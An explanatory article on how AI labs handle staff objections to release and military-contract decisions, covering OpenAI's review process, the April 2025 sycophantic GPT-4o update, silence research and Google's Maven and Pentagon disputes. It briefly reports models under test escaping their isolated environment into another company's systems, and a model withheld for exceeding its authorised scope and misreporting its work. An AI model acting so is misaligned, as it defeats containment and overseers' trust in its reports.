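# Protected internal forums for dissent over deployment decisions at AI labs

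## How AI labs decide on a release, and how objections get lost

A dissent forum is a recognised place inside an organisation where staff can argue against a pending or past decision before colleagues and decision-makers. A protected forum also has rules against retaliation, meaning harm to a person's job, pay, access or standing for objecting. At an AI lab, the decisions most important to debate are deployment decisions, which are about whether to release a model, widen access to it or put it to a new use, inside or outside the company. Changes to the lab's safety framework are almost as important to debate. This framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards a model needs before release.

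Employees are often best placed to see that a release decision is wrong, because they ran the tests and know which tests nobody ran. Outsiders usually learn of a release on the day it happens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the State Department and NASA faced this problem long before AI companies did, and each has a formal procedure for employees to record disagreement. What an employee of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) or Google can do with an objection depends first on how the company makes its decisions.

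### From test results to a release

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, broadly follow the same release process. Staff test the model, an internal safety group reviews the results, executives decide whether to release it, and a board oversees the executives. OpenAI has published its process in enough detail to follow step by step.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks AI capabilities in three areas that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before a release, staff run automated tests with warning scores that the company set in advance. They can follow these with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw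 out dangerous behaviour. A report on the results then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, further evidence-gathering or, if it finds the safeguards too weak, other conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership may decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

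The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's executives. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Quartz reported in September 2024 that executives would have to brief the committee on the safety tests of major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch over safety concerns. Anthropic has an additional overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the company's board. In April 2026 Anthropic required regular briefings of the Trust and gave it the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

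Under OpenAI's framework, anyone at the company may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive material. Anyone may also report a suspected breach of the framework, or a concern about how the company carries it out, through a separate policy on raising concerns. But the framework has no step at which an employee who thinks the recommendation is mistaken can tell the group or the executives and receive an answer. It also sets no deadline for supplying the summary, so the employee may not see it until after the launch.

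Many releases never enter this procedure, which applies only when a release could plausibly cross a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. An incremental update qualifies only if its capabilities jump unexpectedly. In April 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks and left it to other policies, because it judged that such risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

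OpenAI added to these rules in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers harm on a smaller scale (more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident) and adds manipulation and loss of control over a model. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An objector who can see the document can then point to one of those conditions and show that it has been met.

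OpenAI was changing its rules again within months. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. A day earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, had relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind that work in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review to move from research to employee use and another before public release, so an objection could affect the decision at more than one point. However, OpenAI says only that it "may" review its determinations with the Safety Advisory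 Group.

### What can happen to one objection

Suppose that five days before a launch, an engineer finds that her colleagues tested the model's cyberattack abilities without the software tools that customers will be able to connect to it. She thinks the scores understate what the model can do.

In a dissent forum, she would present her argument to her colleagues and the people making the decision. Someone who ran the tests might show that the tools make no difference. Someone else might have noticed the same gap in the biology tests, which would broaden the objection. The forum is useful because people with relevant knowledge can examine the claim while it can still affect the decision. But a forum alone doesn't oblige anyone to act on the objection, so the launch can go ahead while the thread is still open.

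A formal dissent is a written objection that a procedure requires someone to record and answer. Under stronger procedures, a named official must give reasons by a set date, and the dissenter can take an unresolved objection to the chief executive or the board. Even if the dissenter loses, there is a dated record of the dissenter's prediction and the company's reasons for rejecting it, which anyone investigating a later accident can read.

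A reporting channel is a route, often anonymous, for reporting misconduct or a breach of policy. The person who receives the engineer's report has to ask whether anyone broke a rule. On the facts so far, someone may have, and an investigator at OpenAI could check, because the company's framework calls for testing with the best available tools. But if the testers had followed every rule and the engineer simply believed that the company had set its danger threshold too high, there would be no breach to investigate. The channel would then be of little use to her, even though this second objection could matter far more than the first. Much of the serious disagreement about releases is probably of this kind, between people who accept the same test results but differ on how much risk to take.

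Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, which can be done through an internal channel or by writing to an outside body such as a regulator. An engineer who goes outside the organisation risks her job and may breach a confidentiality agreement. Whether the law protects her depends on what she discloses and to whom. If she suffers for it, some of her colleagues will stay silent next time even though nobody has punished them, which lawyers and researchers call a chilling effect.

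### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. In late April, OpenAI replaced it with an updated version that turned out to be sycophantic. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The case is unusually well documented because the company published two post-mortems and New York Times reporters later spoke to more than 40 current and former employees.

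The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write many responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreement. OpenAI judged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

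The update then went through the company's usual checks. The offline evaluations, in which staff run the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that people who tried this version, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process. No release test measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

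The remaining check was what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk at length with each new model before launch. The two accounts differ on what these testers reported. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and that some had said the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more definite complaint. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH off, too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish in its praise. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, to discuss the sycophancy problem.

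Both accounts could be true. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and people can discuss a fault at length on Slack without anyone recording it as a finding against a particular launch. Neither source is disinterested, since OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and some of the employees may have wanted to distance themselves from it. The difference still matters a great deal for anyone designing a forum. In OpenAI's version, the testers felt uneasy but could not put the problem into words, whereas in the reporters' version they had correctly identified the fault but the decision did not reflect it.

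OpenAI says openly that it had good test scores and satisfied users in favor of launching, and only what it called the subjective flags of expert testers against it. It launched, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. It did not mention that testers had had doubts. OpenAI disclosed those doubts in its second post, on 2 May, though it had no evident obligation to do so.

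Restoring the previous version did not fully solve the problem. That version dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counted it among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period; nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn version was live for about four days, so it can't have contributed much to most of these cases, but they show that the behaviour the testers disliked was more than a matter of taste.

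In its second post, OpenAI also announced changes to its launch rules. It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would treat deception, hallucination (confidently making things up), unreliability and personality faults as grounds for stopping one. It committed to blocking a launch on qualitative evidence even when the A/B test looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteer users try a model early, and publish known limitations even with small updates.

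These are real changes to how evidence is weighed, but they don't change the standing of the person who supplies it. Under these rules, a tester who thinks a model is off still has no right to a written answer, and no route to the board if the product team disagrees. The new commitment depends on the executives who made the mistake in April 2025 judging the next qualitative warning better, and the pressure on them has not let up. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

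Some later evidence favours OpenAI. In September 2026 it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of how the model behaved. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about the work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain was giving the company's verdict, however, so outsiders can learn little from the episode about whether staff had to fight for the decision.

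Objectors who argue informally can also get the outcome they want. In 2020 OpenAI staff debated, in memos and on Slack, whether to let Replika, an app for creating AI companions, keep using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, had tested the technology with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it had sometimes given disturbing, detailed guidance. Others replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not establish that the debate caused either outcome. Unlike the GPT-4o testers, though, these objectors had test results, and the decision concerned one customer at a time when OpenAI was much smaller.

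### Why employees stay silent

The GPT-4o testers spoke up, but many employees who see a problem never do. Organisational psychologists have studied why.

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about times when they had kept a concern from the people above them. They found that 85% could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The reason employees gave most often was fear of being labelled a troublemaker or complainer and losing relationships they valued as a result. Fewer cited fear of outright punishment. About a quarter said that speaking up would have made no difference.

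The study is small and relies on what people remember and are willing to admit. It also cannot show how many of the unspoken concerns were right. Still, the reasons people gave are informative, because the usual remedies address only some of them. A ban on retaliation covers dismissal and demotion but does much less about colleagues who stop inviting someone to meetings. Anonymity may help people who fear being labeled, but it does nothing for those who expect the company to ignore their message. They need evidence that someone reads objections and replies to them.

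James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the beliefs underneath the fear. They began with interviews of about 190 people at a large technology company, and noticed that many held back even without a threatening boss or a bad experience to point to. They seemed to be following rules about speaking up that they had brought with them and never examined. Detert and Edmondson identified five:

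- The boss feels attached to the way things are done now, and will hear criticism of it as criticism of the boss.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a ready solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss by raising a problem in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

The researchers then turned these beliefs into a questionnaire and gave it to further samples of working adults. People who held the beliefs more strongly reported more silence, even after the researchers controlled for personality and for how open people's managers were. This kind of survey cannot prove that the beliefs cause the silence, because someone who has kept quiet for years might adopt them afterwards as an excuse.

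If these beliefs do cause silence, a company cannot cure it merely by appointing approachable managers. The belief that objections need solid data would stop warnings like the one the GPT-4o testers gave, which was a trained impression without numbers. The belief about public embarrassment discourages objections in any open forum where executives take part, and the belief about going over the boss's head discourages escalation. A company can contradict these beliefs with a written procedure that allows staff to object without data, in front of others and above their manager, though staff may not believe it. Some OpenAI staff still lacked that confidence in late 2025 and spoke to the New York Times anonymously for fear of losing their jobs.

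### Whether dissent improves the decision

Protecting dissent is worth the effort only if it leads to better decisions. Dissent takes time, and dissenters are often wrong. The best experimental evidence that dissent helps comes from "hidden profile" studies, in which researchers divide information among group members so that no member can find the right answer alone.

Suppose a group of three must choose among job candidates, and the best one has six strengths and three weaknesses. All three members know the weaknesses, but each knows only two of the strengths, a different two in each case. Each member therefore counts two strengths against three weaknesses and prefers somebody else, even though the group as a whole knows all six strengths. The members will find the best candidate only if they share what each of them alone knows. Groups are bad at this because they tend to talk about what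 everybody already knows and stop looking once they notice that they agree.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a problem of this type with four candidates. Groups whose members all started out preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and better still when one member favoured the right candidate from the start. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. The divided groups discussed the case more intensively, which explained much of the gain. They also focused somewhat less on shared information and on facts that supported their existing preferences.

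The result about wrong first choices suggests that a company can benefit from hearing even a mistaken objection, because answering it leads people to share facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. It also weakens the case for requiring staff to have solid data before they object.

Appointing someone to disagree may help a company less than hearing from someone who sincerely disagrees. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with several versions of a devil's advocate, who was assigned to argue against the majority. The versions differed in whether the others knew the advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the role. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. A plausible explanation is that when people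 know someone was assigned to disagree, they don't need to ask why an intelligent colleague really believes the opposite.

The participants in that study were students, but Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar advantage for sincere dissent among 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, again in groups of three. Groups were biased toward seeking information that supported the option they preferred, and real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. For an AI company, this counts against treating a red team, whose job is to attack the model, as a substitute for hearing employees who think the launch is a mistake. Finding faults in the model is necessary, but the red team's members may not object to the decision to launch.

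These experimental groups closely resemble a release meeting in one respect, which is that knowledge about a new model is also scattered. One team has the cyber scores, another has the usage figures, and a third has spent a week talking to the model. In other respects, the experimental groups work under much easier conditions. The researchers know the right answer, whereas nobody at a release meeting does, and some releases remain disputed for years. The group members are equals with no careers at stake, so the experiments measure the value of dissent once somebody has voiced it, without the obstacles that Milliken and Detert describe. The groups also face no competitor about to launch, and they make the decision themselves, while at OpenAI a group recommends and an executive decides.

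According to OpenAI, the people who made the GPT-4o decision knew that some testers thought the model felt off, but gave this too little weight against the A/B test. Hidden-profile experiments study whether groups pool what their members know, so they have little to teach about a failure that happened after pooling. They fit the reporters' account better, in which a team had a specific diagnosis on a Slack channel and the decision went ahead on the metrics. In that case, a forum that connected the channel with the decision-makers might have been enough. None of these experiments tests the harder case, where the person with the power to decide has heard and understood the objection but prefers the usage figures.

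## Google's open staff forums and the disputes over military contracts

For most of its history, Google let employees argue with the company in front of one another on thousands of mailing lists and on Memegen, a board where staff post jokes about their work and vote on them. At TGIF, an all-hands meeting held weekly until 2019, employees voted on which questions to put to the founders and executives. Nobody had to record or answer their objections, but an engineer with a complaint could reach thousands of colleagues in an afternoon, which few large companies allow.

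Supplying AI to a military is a deployment decision, and Google staff have opposed two such decisions. In 2018 they got the company to give up a Pentagon contract, but in 2026 they failed to stop a much broader one. Executives knew about the objections both times, so the two disputes provide evidence about a situation that the laboratory experiments don't cover.

### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Google joined it in 2017, but most employees learned of this only in early 2018, when someone shared details on an internal mailing list. The news site Gizmodo made the work public that March, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018).

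Employees raised the contract at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended it. They also circulated a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel Maven and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. More than 4,000 employees signed, according to the title of Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), which includes the letter's text. Some later accounts give the number of signatures as only hundreds, which is far too low.

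Google's defence, as summarised in The Week's *Project Maven*, was that the work was "non-offensive", used open-source software available to any cloud customer, and flagged images for a human to review, with the aim of saving lives. A spokesman added that most people had signed the petition before the company had a chance to explain itself, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. This was a reasonable point, since people who sign a petition may have heard only one side. Greene and other employees then hosted several sessions at which speakers argued for and against Maven, an attendee told Gizmodo (2018). The sessions were a sensible response and the closest Google came to a proper dissent forum, because the executive responsible for the contract was in the room and both sides could argue their case.

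The sessions didn't settle the matter, and by mid-May about a dozen employees had resigned. They objected to the use of algorithms in potentially lethal work and complained that executives had become less open and paid less attention to staff. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* puts the number of resignations at "dozens", but reports from the time support the lower figure.

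On 1 June Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

The signatories had asked for more. Google finished the contract instead of cancelling it, and Pichai said the company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Still, the staff's objection to one contract had led to a rule that applied to later ones. That autumn Google cited the principles, among other reasons, when it pulled out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Beatrice Nolan (2026) judges in Fortune that the revolt made the company wary of any work for the US defence industry.

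### New rules and dismissals, 2019 to 2024

Arguments about diversity and politics on Google's internal forums had turned into personal attacks, and strangers had harassed some employees after colleagues leaked their posts. The company's first explicit rules for the lists and boards, described by 9to5Google, addressed these problems by banning trolling and attacks on colleagues and by letting employees and volunteer moderators flag posts for human resources to review.

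In August 2019 Google issued broader "community guidelines". The central instruction was not to disrupt the workday with "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" (Morris, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*, 2019). Google also warned employees against false or misleading statements about its products or business, according to HR Dive. It was hiring moderators to watch the message boards and building a tool for flagging posts (Bloomberg Law, *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore*, 2019).

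The guidelines did not ban arguments about contracts. Under them, employees could still question and debate Google's activities if they did so respectfully. But a military contract is both a company activity and a political issue in the news, so an employee who posted about one had to guess how a moderator would classify the post. Google had also just told employees that it would hold them responsible for their words. Such uncertainty can deter people from writing even acceptable posts.

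In November 2019 Pichai cut TGIF to once a month and limited it mostly to products and business. He blamed leaks, saying people shared the discussions outside the company after every meeting. Leaks do make candour harder, because executives answer more guardedly when they expect to be quoted in the press. But the change also removed most of employees' chances to question the chief executive in front of everyone.

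Later that month Google dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, including one against work for the US border agency. Google said they had repeatedly broken its data security rules by searching for and sharing material outside their own jobs. The employees said the company was punishing them for organising. In December 2020 the US National Labor Relations Board, which enforces a law protecting some collective action by employees, issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully monitoring and firing workers. A judge still had to try the accusation, so the complaint doesn't establish Google's motive. Colleagues deciding whether to speak may have cared less about the motive than about the fact that prominent organisers had lost their jobs.

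The dispute over Timnit Gebru, also in December 2020, concerned research. Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and set conditions for staying. She also criticised the company in an email to an internal list for women and their allies. Google said that it had accepted her resignation, that the email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager, and that the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru said Google had fired her. If Google had identified a reviewer and given written reasons at the start, the two sides could have argued about specific objections.

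The next large confrontation was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google dismissed 28 people within days and more the following week, saying they had disrupted work and prevented colleagues from doing their jobs. Pichai then told staff that Google was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. Occupying an office is different from posting on a mailing list, and most employers would punish it. But the firings also drew attention to the contract. Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, first heard of Nimbus because of them, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

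Liguori herself tried to use the internal channels in 2025. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting and a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles. By her account, moderators deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. Google says Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work. A company can reasonably want civil language at work, but a rule about tone starts to limit what employees can discuss when moderators use it to delete news articles over a word that is also the central claim in the dispute.

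### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

In February 2025 Google deleted the weapons and surveillance pledge from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. He later said that the world had become more dangerous and that the company's basic principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Employees who object to a contract can therefore no longer argue that it breaks a published rule, only that executives misjudged its benefits and harms.

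DeepMind staff heard at an internal meeting in January 2026 that more military agreements were coming (Quartz, 2026). The next month the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google was negotiating over classified work at the time.

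Alex Turner, who researched AI safety at DeepMind, tried to stop that deal from inside the company. He resigned in June and published his account in July, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. The account gives only his side. He mostly left out what people told him in private, and he advises readers to discount his descriptions of those people accordingly.

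Turner first posted a call to support Anthropic in a DeepMind discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He believed Google disapproved of organising in large channels, so he wrote privately to those who had reacted. Within a day or two he had about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought that losing a hundred ordinary engineers would not change Pichai's mind, but that losing one person as hard to replace as Dean might.

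Dean went further in public than any other Google executive by signing a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. But he did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead a new review body, and Turner infers from the final contract that Dean never threatened to resign. That inference is weak, because an executive can argue hard in private and still fail to change a contract.

The review body was part of a 25-page proposal. Turner also wanted binding requirements for human control over targeting and a ban on using AI to profile people in bulk without specific suspicion. Seven senior employees would advise on contracts, with two seats for the cloud business. They could delay a contract by up to ten days but could not veto it. If executives overrode them, a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose it. This was an unusually complete design for formal dissent. On 1 April Turner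 sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him to their subordinates, who liked the idea but told him to expect no answer for months. He never received an assessment.

Other senior managers had assured Turner that Google would not accept a contract allowing all lawful uses. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would and shared it widely, but it did not change their minds. He also sought support outside Google, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio declined to make a statement. Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, told a conference that his association would probably poll its members on the matter, but neither a poll nor a statement followed.

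On 27 April over 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. They argued in part that Google cannot see what anyone asks the model on classified systems or does with the answers, because those systems run on networks cut off from the outside, as The Next Web explains. Google would then have to trust the Pentagon to follow any limit on use. Liguori said management had mainly responded by encouraging staff to trust leadership to sign good contracts.

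News of the signing broke within a day. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 at night from a Signal group. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* reports that Google said it was "proud" to support national security and called providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms a responsible way to do so.

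### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Fewer people signed in 2026. About 5% of a workforce of some 80,000 supported the Maven letter, while the 600 signatories of 2026 were roughly one in 300 of the company's more than 180,000 employees. Pichai could fairly conclude that most staff either accepted the deal or didn't care enough to oppose it. But the number of signatures can't fully explain the outcome. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, also around 5% of their organisation, signed a letter against military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*, and the company kept the contracts. The size of a petition also depends partly on how staff expect the company to respond, since people are less likely to sign when they expect to be ignored or punished.

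The labour market had changed too. Google cut 12,000 jobs in early 2023, and an engineer who fears redundancy is less likely to resign on principle. According to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security who quit over the deal, said that as a tenured academic he did not depend on his Google salary, and he did not blame colleagues who stayed. This explanation fits Google's engineers in general better than it fits the people who build its AI. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers. Those researchers had bargaining power but barely used it collectively. The publicly known resignations over military work, including those of Turner, Mayrhofer, Liguori and the researcher Andreas Kirsch, were spread from June to October,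 after Google had signed, whereas the 2018 resignations came while the company was still deciding whether to renew.

The company's strategy explains more, since Google had already changed direction when it removed the weapons pledge more than a year before the 2026 campaign. Refusing had also become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted comparable terms, and the government's treatment of Anthropic showed what it might do to a company that refused. Google's earlier concession to its staff may also have hurt the 2026 campaign. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after protests, and that the signatures on the Anthropic brief added to their doubts. A company that wanted the work therefore had a reason to show that its employees could no longer make it withdraw.

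The forum's rules probably affected how the argument went more than they affected the outcome. Turner's posts stayed up and drew plenty of support, so staff could still criticise the company openly. But Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since made internal organising structurally more difficult. Even the freer forum of 2018 only let staff find each other and put pressure on executives. Nothing in either year required executives to answer the objections if they were willing to bear that pressure. If Google had been required to reply, it might well have signed the same contract, but someone would have had to explain in writing why Turner's terms were unworkable.

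Some evidence suggests that formal review can still stop military work at Google. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg. Google officially cited a lack of resources. If the review was decisive, a small group with a defined role achieved what hundreds of signatories could not. But that project had an obvious military purpose, and reviewers would have no particular use to assess under an agreement covering all lawful purposes.

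Staff also won a concession through open discussion later in the year, on a matter where Google had much less at stake. When Liguori resigned in October, she revealed that her contract barred her from criticising the company for life. Colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts, and dozens joined a discussion on an internal platform, some posting an emoji that read "1984". Nine days after Liguori's interview with the BBC, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google also dropped the restriction on former employees from new contracts. Kirsch had raised the clause in September through a formal disclosure and says that nothing changed. Because the press also covered the clause, it is hard to know how much the internal discussion contributed,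 but the formal channel alone had produced no visible result.

Google says that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns, "ranging from business ethics to misconduct", and policies against retaliation. Many DeepMind employees in London now want a stronger position. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98% to seek recognition. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that their demands include an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. After talks that the union's officer called a "box-ticking exercise", the union and a second one applied in November to the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says that it has listened to both supporters and opponents and acted in good faith.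 By December, employees were preparing to vote. Steinhorn reports that management argues on legal grounds that a union could bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts its members work on.

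## OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, and the dismissals of 2026

OpenAI's employees also criticise their company openly, on Slack and sometimes on social media. OpenAI has published a policy on how staff may raise concerns and how the company will handle them. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called it the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a frontier AI company, though Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no such policy at the time.

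OpenAI revised its policy on raising concerns in January 2026. Less than nine months later, it dismissed three safety researchers who had been arguing against the direction of its models. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while they believe it dismissed them for objecting. The public evidence doesn't settle which side is right, and that uncertainty is a problem for employees who are thinking of objecting.

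### The disputes of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticising it, and it kept a right to cancel their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, gave up his equity so that he could speak, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Altman wrote that summer that OpenAI had voided both provisions in May and had never cancelled anyone's equity, according to *OpenAI open to federal safety testing*. The threat could still have deterred employees from speaking, since they could not know that OpenAI would never carry it out.

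In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had warned the board that the company's security was too weak. OpenAI accused him of leaking. Aschenbrenner says a team went through all his communications to find the supposed leak, a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Zvi Mowshowitz examined this account in *OpenAI #8*, on his blog thezvi. The company also objected that Aschenbrenner had told a think tank and a friend that governments would probably take over the most advanced AI projects. He says such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and that dozens of former colleagues agreed. In July 2024 OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

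In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, or withhold vested equity from people who criticise it.
- It will offer an anonymous way to take concerns about risks to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
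- It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had already dropped the equity provision that the first principle rules out. The fourth principle is much harder for any company to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the internal routes had failed and then reveal secrets. OpenAI has never agreed to this. When OpenAI (2026) published its revised policy, it repeated that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cited national security as a reason.

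### The policy in 2024 and in 2026

OpenAI issued the earlier version of its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). On 12 January 2026, it replaced that version with one that treats safety concerns as a separate category (OpenAI, 2026).

| Clause | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns covered | Violations of law or company policy on the safe development, testing or use of AI | The same violations, plus any good-faith concern that a product, model or service could cause harm |
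| Channels | Manager, HR, Legal, or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports | For misconduct, these and several others. For safety concerns, ordinary discussion first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who examines the concern | Unnamed "dedicated functions" for misconduct; the responsible team for objections to a launch | Investigators for misconduct; the Compliance team and subject experts for safety concerns |
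| Deadlines | None | For misconduct, normally a receipt within two working days and an update within 30 days. None for safety concerns |
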